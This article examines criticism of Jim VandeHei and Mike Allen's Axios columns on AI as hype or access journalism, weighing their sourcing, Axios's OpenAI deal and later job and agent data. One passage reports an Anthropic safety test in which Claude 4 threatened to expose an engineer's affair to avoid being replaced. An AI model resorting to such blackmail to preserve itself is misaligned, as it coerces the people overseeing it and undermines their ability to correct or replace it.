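# Criticism of Jim VandeHei's AI columns as hype or access journalism

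## The columns, their authors and the older complaint about access

Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen are American journalists who co-founded the news company Axios and write its column *Behind the Curtain*. Since September 2024 they have used the column to warn that artificial intelligence will soon transform office work and endanger society. Much of the warning comes from private conversations with AI executives and other powerful people. Critics accuse them of repeating claims from people who benefit when the public believes those claims, and of overstating what AI will do and how soon. Defenders reply that much of the warning has proved correct.

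### From Politico to Axios

VandeHei covered the White House for The Washington Post before he left to help start Politico, a political news site launched in 2007. Allen, who had also worked at the Post, went with him and wrote Playbook, a morning newsletter for congressional staff, lobbyists and press officers. Playbook had its own jargon. According to BuzzFeed News' *Be Smart*, a January 2018 profile of Allen, the newsletter regularly ran the administration's talking points under the heading "West Wing Mindmeld".

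The two left Politico in 2016 and founded Axios with Roy Schwartz, Politico's former chief revenue officer. In a manifesto for the new company, reprinted by the journalism institute Poynter, VandeHei wrote that "Media is broken — and too often a scam" and complained of stories that ran too long and headlines that did not deliver. The site opened in January 2017, days before Donald Trump's first inauguration. Guests at the launch party included the outgoing vice president, Joe Biden, and the incoming Trump aides Sean Spicer and Kellyanne Conway, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

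Axios calls its format "Smart Brevity". Writers break a story into bullet points under stock labels such as "Why it matters", "Be smart" and "The bottom line", and in the first year most stories ran 200 to 400 words. Much of its revenue comes from companies that sponsor the newsletters. A source told BuzzFeed News that a week's sponsorship of Allen's newsletter, Axios AM, cost about $75,000. By 2020 sponsorships brought in half of the company's $58 million in revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated by Medianut, a newsletter on the media business.

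The Washington Post's *Axios, valued at $525 million, to be sold to Cox Enterprises* (2022) reported that Cox, a family-owned company in Atlanta, agreed in August 2022 to take 70 percent of Axios, which the two sides valued at $525 million. The founders kept large stakes, and Cox Enterprises (2022) announced that the founders would keep making editorial decisions. VandeHei was still chief executive in August 2026, when he discussed Axios's deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with Columbia Journalism Review.

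### The AI columns

Seven columns contain most of the argument about AI. VandeHei wrote "Jobs crisis in plain sight" alone and without the *Behind the Curtain* label, and he co-wrote the other six.

- "Your personal Ph.D. army", 30 September 2024: a prediction that the biggest AI models would match a Ph.D. student as soon as the following year.
- "Coming soon: Ph.D.-level super-agents", 19 January 2025: word from insiders of an imminent breakthrough in agents, AI systems that carry out a task of many steps by themselves.
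- "A white-collar bloodbath", 28 May 2025: the forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.
- "Jobs crisis in plain sight", 27 September 2025: news that 20 chief executives had all told the pair they were scaling back their hiring plans.
- "How an AI job apocalypse unfolds", 29 October 2025: a reading of Amazon's 14,000 white-collar job cuts, and of similar moves elsewhere, as public signs of what executives had been saying privately.
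- "AI 2027: The reckoning", 22 November 2026: a warning from more than 50 leaders that cyberattacks would be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months.
- "When reality shouts", 24 November 2026: an appeal to the media, the White House and Congress to believe what AI companies say about the danger.

VandeHei and Allen's later columns on the subject include "The job replacement AI machine" (January 2026), which opens by acknowledging that there was little evidence yet of AI destroying large numbers of white-collar jobs, and "We've been warned" (April 2026), which lists six recent facts about the industry.

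The columns rely unusually heavily on private conversations. In May 2025 VandeHei and Allen cited talks with "scores of CEOs", and on 24 November 2026 they said they had consulted hundreds of people involved in building and regulating AI. Some of these people, most notably Amodei, speak on the record. For most of the others, the columns give only a count and a summary of the mood, so readers cannot tell who they were, how the questions were worded or which answers VandeHei and Allen left out.

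Axios labels the two November 2026 pieces "Column" but does not class them as opinion; in the data behind each page, it has set a field named "opinion" to "false". That classification is questionable at least for "When reality shouts", which tells Congress what its only short-term priority should be.

### Access and hype

Access journalism is reporting that depends on closeness to powerful sources and is suspected of going easy on them to keep it. An official or executive knows things that other people don't, and can choose which reporter to tell. Even without an agreement, a reporter whose standing depends on hearing first has a reason to write the story in a form the source will accept, because he will want another one later.

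Hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence, whether it predicts benefit or harm. A forecast of mass unemployment can be hype just as a forecast of a cancer cure can. The charges of hype and access journalism tend to overlap when a column relies on a source who gains if people believe the claim, such as an executive describing the power of his own product, but either charge can be true without the other.

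An early Axios scoop shows the difference between access journalism and hype. In May 2017 Jonathan Swan, then the site's White House reporter, revealed that Trump had decided to leave the Paris climate agreement. The story relied on close sourcing and was correct. A rival reporter told BuzzFeed News that senior officials who should have known before Swan did not. When VandeHei appeared on the podcast *Pod Save America*, Jon Lovett, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, objected that Axios had explained the decision's importance as a win for Trump and a defeat for Democrats, and had left out what it would do to the planet. He was complaining about whose view of the event readers got, and disputed no fact in the story. Hype can occur without access, as it would if an economist who had never met an AI executive misread the labour statistics and predicted a collapse in hiring that never came.

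The two charges therefore call for different evidence. The access charge depends on who spoke in the published piece, who stayed anonymous, and whether anyone with a contrary interest got to answer. A forecast that later comes true does not refute it. The hype charge depends on how well the evidence supported a claim when the writer made it. Later events help in judging that, but only partly, because a thinly supported forecast can come true by luck.

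### The complaint over political coverage

Critics accused Axios of access journalism in its political coverage years before AI became the column's theme. White House reporters joked that "Axios" was Greek for "access", though Allen pointed out that it means "worthy". The Free Press' *Axios Founders*, the introduction to a long interview with VandeHei and Allen, reports that some people see them as "the swampiest of swamp creatures" and others as two of the most successful entrepreneurs in new media.

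Alex Shephard made the basic case in The New Republic in May 2017, when Axios was about a hundred days old. He granted that an unvarnished account of what the White House was thinking could be extremely useful. But he argued that the aides supplying it were fighting one another and lying constantly, and that Allen dutifully passed on their words before 7 a.m. in a format with almost no room for context. Shephard's phrase for this was "stenographer for the powerful". He also thought Axios had a commercial reason to continue, since it wanted business readers who would pay for early information and had BP, Walmart and Koch Industries as launch sponsors. His article mentions AI once, in passing, when it refers to the site's many features on Elon Musk and "the coming AI apocalypse".

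A year and a half later the magazine had a filmed example. Swan had recorded Trump saying that he might end birthright citizenship by executive order, and Axios used the clip to promote its new television show. Swan noted that the president's power to do this was disputed, but he did not challenge Trump's false statement that no other country grants citizenship by birth. Axios's first report did not discuss how improbable the plan was. The New Republic's *Axios is a distillation of political journalism's worst instincts* (2018) took this as proof that the scoop outweighed everything else for Axios. The article rejected the cruder accusation that the founders trade favourable items for exclusives.

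The criticism in 2025 was angrier and was aimed directly at a column by VandeHei and Allen. That July the two wrote that Trump had "crushed his first six months in historic ways" and puzzled over his low approval ratings. Judd Legum, who writes the newsletter Popular Information, found that their only sources were "Trump advisers", "a longtime Trump aide" and "Trump aides". He conceded that they had mentioned the deficit, the Medicaid cuts and the Epstein controversy as possible reasons for the poor polling, but listed omissions including the pardons for the January 6 rioters and the cuts to cancer research. He argued that the two men hold conservative economic views and take them for fact.

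Techdirt, a technology and policy blog, built on Legum's article a few days later and called the Axios method "stenography masquerading as journalism". It added that an Axios story about the intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard, who had accused Obama of treason over the 2016 election, corrected her central claim only after some 25 paragraphs.

Legum's audit of the sources is the best evidence in these pieces, because anyone can repeat it. His remarks on money are weaker. Koch Industries sponsored Axios and Cox's owners have supported conservative causes, but that does not show that either affected what Axios published. Techdirt mostly repeats Legum and should not count as independent evidence. There is also evidence against the complaint from the years when it was loudest, because Swan and Allen both published items that reporters afraid of losing their sources would have withheld. Swan reported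 that Trump's working day began at 11 a.m. after three hours of television, phone calls and tweeting, and Allen published a text message in which Spicer threatened to report him to the authorities.

Axios's founders have never accepted that access is bad in itself. VandeHei told BuzzFeed News that "it's dumb" to say so, and that what matters is what a reporter does with the access. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2018, excerpted by Nieman Lab (2018), the founders said that they "strongly disagree with the concept" of access journalism because it implies that the source is using the reporter. They argued that constant contact with the people who make the news lets Axios check stories with those at the top.

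Axios spokesman Jake Wilkins told Legum that the company provides "essential clinical reporting drawn from conversations with top leaders and experts", that the columns contain "analysis — never opinion", and that Axios stands by its journalism. This does not address Legum's complaint that the conversations had all been with one side, because Wilkins cited those conversations as the reporting's credential.

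VandeHei had given a fuller defence that February, in *Jim VandeHei: Axios coverage in Trump era*, after readers had called him names from a "Beta Soy Boy" to a soulless suck-up. He named three ways Axios differs from older media. It has no editorial page, because readers struggle to tell opinion from news when both come from the same institution. It asks all staff, including business staff, to keep their political leanings off social media. It also trains every new writer and editor in Smart Brevity. He explained why Axios writes "Gulf of America" and notes the older name in brackets, though it had signed a letter protesting Trump's decision to bar Associated Press reporters from the Oval Office for refusing to do the same. He promised that Axios would cover every topic, "from Trump to AI", clinically and unemotionally, like a doctor.

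The first two rules are reasonable protection against partisanship, or at least against the appearance of it, but they do little about dependence on sources. A reporter can keep his political views private and still rely on the people who return his calls for his understanding of events. None of the rules VandeHei lists requires a writer to seek out someone who would be worse off if readers believed the source's account.

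All of this criticism concerns political coverage, mostly of Trump, and it does not automatically apply to the AI columns. The authors, the format and the habit of reporting what powerful people say in private are the same, but the sources are in a different position. A White House aide who tells Allen that the president is winning says what his employer wants the public to hear. When Amodei says that products like his own may put millions of people out of work, it is much less obvious whose interest the statement serves.

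## The charge that the columns pass on executives' self-serving claims

Most critics who ask whose interest these warnings serve have one column in mind, "A white-collar bloodbath". Axios published it the week after Anthropic released Claude 4, then the newest version of its chatbot. VandeHei and Allen based it on an interview with Amodei at his office in San Francisco.

### What the column contains

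The column opens with Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. VandeHei and Allen presented Amodei as the one AI executive willing to say on the record what others had told them privately. He said that companies like his had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people have no job.

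Alongside the interview, the two authors gave a scenario for how the job losses would happen. AI companies keep improving their models. Washington says little, because it fears losing ground to China or frightening workers, and most Americans pay no attention. Then, "almost overnight", employers stop opening new jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and give the work to AI agents.

The column cites three other people in support of the warning, but no independent economist. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, predicted that entry-level jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated". Mark Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that Meta would probably have an AI able to work as a mid-level engineer during 2025. Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, had written in The New York Times that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder.

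VandeHei and Allen listed job cuts at three companies as signs that the change had begun: Microsoft (6,000 workers, about 3% of the company), Walmart (1,500 corporate jobs) and the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike (500 jobs, 5%). They included the company's own words about AI only for CrowdStrike. They gave no cause for Microsoft's cuts, and the explanation for Walmart's, "in anticipation of the big shift ahead", is their wording. They added that all of the "scores of CEOs" they had talked to were working out how to replace people at scale.

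A paragraph headed "An irony" notes that Amodei described these fears after a day onstage promoting his technology. It then describes an Anthropic safety test in which Claude 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair after reading emails suggesting it would soon be replaced. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction and said workers were "a little bit better off" for the warning.

The very short passage headed "The other side" contains only an argument for optimism from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who remarks that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Altman sells the same kind of product as Amodei but disagrees with him about how happily things will turn out. Nobody in the passage questions whether the technology can do the work.

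Further down, in a line marked "Full disclosure," VandeHei and Allen wrote that Axios managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before the company approves it. They also wrote that every chief executive was doing this privately or soon would be.

### The critics of Amodei

Allison Morrow of CNN responded within days. If the head of a soda company announced that soda-making technology was about to ruin the world economy, she wrote, people would think him a liar or a crank. She noted that Amodei "didn't cite any research or evidence for that 50% estimate", and none appears in the column. He made the claim, she argued, because he is a salesman with an interest in making his product look inevitable and frighteningly powerful. She also quoted the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, an AI optimist, who pointed out that the country once had more than two million secretaries and predicted that AI would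 raise total employment.

Morrow asked Aaron Sojourner, a labour economist at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, about the scenario of 10% growth with 20% of people out of work. He said it would take "a 30% jump in labor productivity", meaning output per hour worked, and compared this with the spread of computers in the 1980s and 1990s, when productivity grew 2% to 3%. Simple arithmetic gives a figure close to his 30%. When Sojourner commented, US unemployment was a little over 4%, so about 96 of every 100 people in the labour force had jobs, compared with 80 at 20% unemployment. If those 80 produce 10% more than the 96 did, each produces 1.10 × 96/80 = 1.32 times as much.

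Even if the job losses were spread over five years, the slow end of Amodei's range, productivity would still have to rise about 14% a year for the economy to grow 10% in each of those years. This is a good objection to the scenario, which Amodei offered only as one possibility. It doesn't apply to his jobs forecast, since entry-level jobs could vanish in an economy that grew slowly or shrank.

Morrow's low opinion of the technology, which she thought would hit its limits "fast", now looks mistaken, but her complaint about the missing evidence doesn't depend on that opinion.

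Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, made a moral objection in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh* (2025). His reply to an executive who warns that what he is building will take people's jobs was "Then stop." Romero argued that anyone who expects to do such damage has a duty to avoid it or at least compensate for it. This objection is strongest if Amodei is right. In making it, Romero criticized VandeHei and Allen only for their title, which he considered gruesome.

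The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson treated the jobs warning as one in a series. Altman had talked of existential risk in 2023, and by 2026 he and his peers had moved on to jobs and cybersecurity. "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch," Olson (2026) wrote in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. But she conceded that Anthropic had "unsettling" evidence for its claims about its Mythos model's hacking ability. So a frightening claim can be both good marketing and true. That October, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) still applied the argument to warnings of extinction.

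By then the executives had changed their position somewhat. Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about the economic impact. Olson, in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*, found the timing suspiciously convenient, because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to a public that had grown warier of AI.

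She may be right. But if alarm sells software to employers and calm sells shares to pension funds, self-interest can explain anything an executive says, so it doesn't help much in telling which statements are true. If Anthropic had a single sales pitch, it would presumably also have kept its messages more consistent. In May 2026 its co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might well displace human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Two months later the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

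### The critics of VandeHei and Allen

It is fairly ordinary for an executive to exaggerate, but the two journalists are accused of letting him do it. A year before the column, the scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen described this as a general habit in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). He wrote that news coverage of AI "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes their claims about the technology at face value.

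Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and one of the industry's loudest critics, applied the complaint to Axios. In *Sincerity Wins The War*, he wrote that Amodei had offered no data and that Axios "simply accepted that he said something and wrote it down". He cited Morrow's article as proof that a mainstream reporter could do better. As a test, he proposed finding a company that had laid off, say, ten people and showing which AI system now does their work, how, and how well; VandeHei and Allen described no such case.

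That is a fair standard, and more useful than speculation about motives. But Zitron overstated his case. The column records that critics accuse Amodei of "hyping it up" and mentions that he had spent the day selling. Zitron was also as certain as Amodei, insisting that Anthropic had made nothing that could replace a worker. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* has since attacked Zitron's wider case that AI is a bubble.

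Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, said in 2025 that VandeHei and Allen "absolutely lap up" Amodei's words and that they share an employer's interest in the story. The best evidence of that interest is the hiring rule they disclosed themselves. VandeHei runs a company of about 450 people, and in March 2026 he told a panel hosted by OpenAI that Axios was doing twice the work in technology with half the employees, according to the transcript of OpenAI's *AI in Newsrooms* (2026). An employer in that position has an easier time if his staff believe automation is unavoidable.

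Still, being a chief executive makes VandeHei a good source on how his own company decides whether to fill a job. He told readers about it when, by his account, few other chief executives would.

### Whose word readers have to take

The critics' charge can be checked claim by claim against the text.

| Claim in the column | Who supplied it | Interest in having it believed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | Amodei | Sells AI to employers and raises money from investors |
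| AI will work as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Zuckerberg | Building that AI at Meta |
| Jobs for the under-30s will be "eviscerated" | Bannon | Political; no AI product to sell |
| AI is breaking the bottom rungs of careers | Raman, LinkedIn | LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI and part-owns OpenAI |
| Every chief executive consulted is trying to replace workers | Unnamed chief executives | Unknown, because readers can't tell who they are |
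| Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike are cutting jobs | The companies | Little doubt about the numbers; "AI" may flatter the reasons |
| People use AI mainly to help with work, so far | Anthropic's research | Runs against its chief executive's warning |

Almost every claim about the future comes from a source with a stake in it. Readers can confirm the job cuts without trusting anyone at an AI company, but they can't tell from the cuts alone whether AI caused them. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios a year later that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any staff cut.

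The unnamed chief executives deserve a little more credit than the critics give them, because they are the best available sources on their own plans to hire fewer people. They are much weaker sources on whether AI will be able to do the work, and VandeHei and Allen treated the two questions as one when they wrote that companies would switch "the second" the technology was good enough.

The "An irony" paragraph partly answers the complaint, since it makes clear that Amodei has something to sell. But readers who know to discount his forecast still need an estimate from someone without that interest to judge by how much, and VandeHei and Allen supplied none. They also adopted the forecast as their own, so a caveat about Amodei no longer covers it. They wrote "That scenario has begun" and "Few doubt it's coming fast." Before listing any remedies, they said that none would change "the reality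 we've sketched above".

Amodei answered the sceptics by saying they should ask themselves "what if they're right?" This is a reasonable argument for preparing, since a government doesn't need to think mass unemployment is likely before studying how to pay for it. But it doesn't support the figure of one half, because the same question could be asked about any figure.

Amodei also proposed a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model would go to the government for redistribution. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said. The proposal is some evidence of sincerity, and it would provide some of the compensation that Romero wanted. But Amodei risked little by making it, since no such tax was close to becoming law and his competitors would have to pay it too. VandeHei and Allen wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars. At 3%, each trillion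 requires about $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly what the whole US economy produces in a year. So even a proposal against Amodei's interest came with an enormous claim about how much his industry would earn, and VandeHei and Allen reported it without doing this calculation.

Axios did publish much of what the column lacked, two days later and under other bylines. *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that many economists expected a milder effect, and that critics saw a "vested interest" in the talk of AI leaders who had huge sums to raise. It also reported that Klarna, a payments firm that had set out to replace workers with AI, was hiring more support staff because customers wanted to talk to a person. IBM had predicted in 2023 that AI could soon replace around 8,000 jobs, but two years later it had replaced a couple of hundred people in human resources while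 hiring more programmers and salespeople.

This defends Axios as a news organisation better than it defends VandeHei and Allen, who could have made the same calls before they published.

### OpenAI's money

The critics' other objection concerns Axios's finances. On 15 January 2025, Axios and OpenAI announced a three-year deal. Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI would pay for Axios to open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, ChatGPT would answer questions with attributed summaries and quotations from Axios stories, and Axios could build products with OpenAI's technology. VandeHei (2025) wrote in *Axios, OpenAI go big in local* that all Axios staff also got OpenAI's business software.

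The arrangement has since grown to thirteen newsletters. It also lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's free articles, according to *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), the Columbia Journalism Review article for which VandeHei gave his August interview. Neither company would say how much the deal is worth or whether it prevents Axios from suing OpenAI. VandeHei had told Nieman Lab (2025) that the amount was "significant" but that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI".

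"Coming soon: Ph.D.-level super-agents" appeared in Axios four days after the deal was announced. It named OpenAI as the possible source of an imminent breakthrough, reported that Altman would brief government officials on 30 January, and said that several OpenAI employees were "both jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. Its two writers, one of them Axios's chief executive, warned that AI investors have reason to exaggerate small advances "to juice valuations", but the text never mentions the deal, which gave Axios an interest of its own.

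In *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a “PhD-Level” Human-Tier Intelligence*, Tangermann of the technology site Futurism called VandeHei and Allen "hardly neutral observers", pointing to the partnership announced the week before. He also reported their caveats, including a complaint by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown about "vague AI hype".

The overlap may go back further. VandeHei told Nieman Lab that the two companies had spent six months brainstorming. If those months immediately preceded the announcement, the companies were already talking when "Your personal Ph.D. army" appeared in September 2024.

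The January omission was part of a pattern. CJR found that Axios does not disclose the deal in most of its coverage of OpenAI, unless the story is about media deals. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), which is about such a deal, mentions it, but the May 2026 story on the quarrel between OpenAI and Anthropic over jobs does not. An Axios employee told CJR anonymously that the lack of transparency had contributed to unease among reporters.

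VandeHei was unworried when CJR asked him about conflicts of interest. He said the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted: "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write." He said it is up to readers to judge whether Axios favours OpenAI or any other sponsor, and "the market will set the relationship". This is a weak answer while most of the coverage omits the deal, because readers can't take into account a payment they don't know about.

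The coverage is a better defence. Axios has reported allegations that ChatGPT played a part in teenagers' suicides and has followed each stage of OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk. Its local reporters have covered disputes over data centres in cities where OpenAI helped fund its coverage. In its story on the jobs quarrel, Axios accused both labs of "trading in hype and doom". OpenAI's money has plainly not stopped critical reporting. But the national technology desk does much of this work, and its reporters didn't negotiate the contract. Newspapers normally keep the people who sell to a company apart from the people who write about it, whereas VandeHei does both.

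The deal explains little about "A white-collar bloodbath". It gives Axios no stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals, and a columnist trying to please OpenAI would hardly have given Amodei most of a long column and Altman a single quotation. VandeHei and Allen should still have mentioned the money in that column, since the one man they quoted for "the other side" runs the company that pays it. Axios may soon have more such interests to declare. *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026) reports that Axios was preparing to supply news feeds to AI models and agents as a new source of revenue.

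## The charge of overstatement and the case that the warnings were justified

A source who gains from a forecast can still be right, so the forecasts need checking against what happened. The deadlines for some forecasts that VandeHei and Allen published have already passed, but the best known, Amodei's jobs forecast, runs to May 2030.

### A breakthrough "in coming weeks"

The super-agents column of 19 January 2025 made the prediction with the shortest deadline. VandeHei and Allen told Axios readers that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would "in coming weeks" announce a breakthrough that "unleashes Ph.D.-level super-agents to do complex human tasks". They wrote that such an agent could design, test and deliver new, working payment software on request. It could also search thousands of sources to assess an investment better than a team of people could, or plan a company retreat, down to booking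 dinner in a private room.

In the column itself, VandeHei and Allen warned that the AI world was "full of hype" and that most people struggled to get human-quality work out of the best models. They added that agents would "flop" unless customers could trust them, because the models still made things up.

Tangermann doubted the payment-software example most, since he expected the models of the day to stumble as soon as anyone gave them such a task. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher whom both articles quoted on "vague AI hype", had also written that the company had "not yet achieved superintelligence". On 20 January, the day after the column, Altman posted that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and told followers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

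Altman's post is a weak rebuttal of the column. He denied that OpenAI had built AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) or would deploy it the next month, but VandeHei and Allen had claimed neither. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, traced the post to rumours on X and didn't mention Axios. She also noted that Altman had written earlier that month that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, so he had helped raise expectations himself.

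OpenAI then released two agents within two weeks of his post. Operator, which came out on 23 January, used a web browser on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported that the model behind it completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses copies of shopping sites and forums, it scored 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. In OpenAI's own trials, the model put a grocery list into a to-do app ten times out of ten, but completed a search for a Seattle townhouse only three times out of ten. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) said the release offered only "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries".

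The other agent, deep research, was better. It spent 5 to 30 minutes reading online sources, then wrote a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it answered 26.6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in more than 100 subjects, compared with 9.1% for the company's earlier o1 model. OpenAI compared its reports to a research analyst's, but admitted that the tool sometimes invented facts and could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour.

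VandeHei and Allen were right about the timing and right that the news would be about agents, but they overestimated how good the agents would be. Deep research came fairly close to their investment example, and Operator could book a table while its owner watched, but neither could build payment software from a one-line request. An unnamed insider had told them about "the ability to do deep research at a scale and scope we haven't seen". This may well have described the unreleased product, though Google already sold a tool with the same name. If so, their access got them an accurate release date but a poor estimate of quality, which is roughly what one would expect from insiders excited about their own work.

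### What agents can do now

The best evidence on whether the column was wrong or just early is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. At the time, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same comparison, so the top score isn't typical even among leading models.

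Other measures have moved the same way. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) cites figures showing that the length of tasks the leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is better evidence than a remark in an interview, because a company can be punished for a false figure in such a filing. But engineers still direct and review the work, so the figure does not mean that Claude does 90% of the job.

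Something like the payment-software example now happens on a small scale. In September 2026, Altman told Allen about a person who built software with an earlier OpenAI model and sold it to 50 customers at around $500 a month. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* called this and a similar example "a hypothesis with anecdotes attached", because nobody had shown how many such businesses survive.

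The column was right about the direction of the technology but at least a year early, which is a serious error in a forecast measured in weeks. A manager who stopped hiring in February 2025 because super-agents were about to arrive would have spent the rest of the year without the staff or the agents. Even now, the best agent fails nearly three in five freelance projects. But anyone who judged the technology by Operator's disappointing launch would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

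Everyday use of AI has changed less than its test scores. VandeHei and Allen wrote in September 2026 that most people still found AI "only modestly useful, a more clever Google search". This matters for the jobs forecast because an agent that can do a job doesn't displace workers until employers use it to do that job.

### The jobs forecast

VandeHei and Allen reported Amodei's forecast that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a window that opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. Because the forecast uses "could" and gives no probability, even low unemployment in 2030 wouldn't strictly refute it. This is a defect in the forecast, and odds would have served readers better.

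So far unemployment has fallen rather than risen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a rate of 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. For the overall rate to reach 10% by May 2030 with today's labour force, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about ten million, or roughly 240,000 a month.

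The low unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is, though. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year because the labour force shrank by a million. The number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000. The economist Dean Baker said in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that with net immigration near zero, even slow job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The graduate figure also leaves out everyone under 25, the people most likely to be looking for an entry-level job.

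In a July 2026 essay, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that customers use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. Unemployment had not worsened in the first group relative to the second, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he found that hiring of young workers in the most affected jobs had weakened.

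*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the fullest study of those young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no widespread job loss across the economy.

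Two details fit the "white-collar bloodbath" column fairly well. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from firing them, as VandeHei and Allen had predicted. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with those tasks. But nothing has happened "almost overnight". By a crude projection, if the gap kept growing by four points every eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which is less than one half even if AI accounts for the whole gap.

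AI may not account for the whole gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive and caution that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. They found that the risk began rising in occupations exposed to AI in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and then levelled off. After they accounted for rising interest rates, the launch explained almost nothing more. They also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

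This is strong evidence against blaming ChatGPT for the slump that began in 2022, but weaker evidence about the present. The insurance records stop in October 2025 and the job histories in December 2024, before the big gains in agents. Graduates who have never had a job also usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap they measured kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates were a poor explanation for the unusually large fall in entry-level hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, citing national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no effect on total employment and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, particularly of juniors.

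AI is probably making it harder for some young people to get a first office job, though nobody has measured the effect well. That is a much smaller effect than the forecast described, and smaller than VandeHei claimed in Axios (2025) that September, when he wrote of "a jobs crisis unfolding in plain sight across America". He was describing the present, so he can't defend the claim by pointing to a 2030 deadline, and the payroll records don't support it.

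Amodei himself has wavered. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. His more hopeful remarks to Dimon in May drew on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce. If AI made legal work cheap, clients might want enough of it to keep lawyers busy. But as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could still bring "big disruption". In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. His view of the danger seems to have become less certain but not much milder, which complicates the suspicion that he became more optimistic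 to sell shares.

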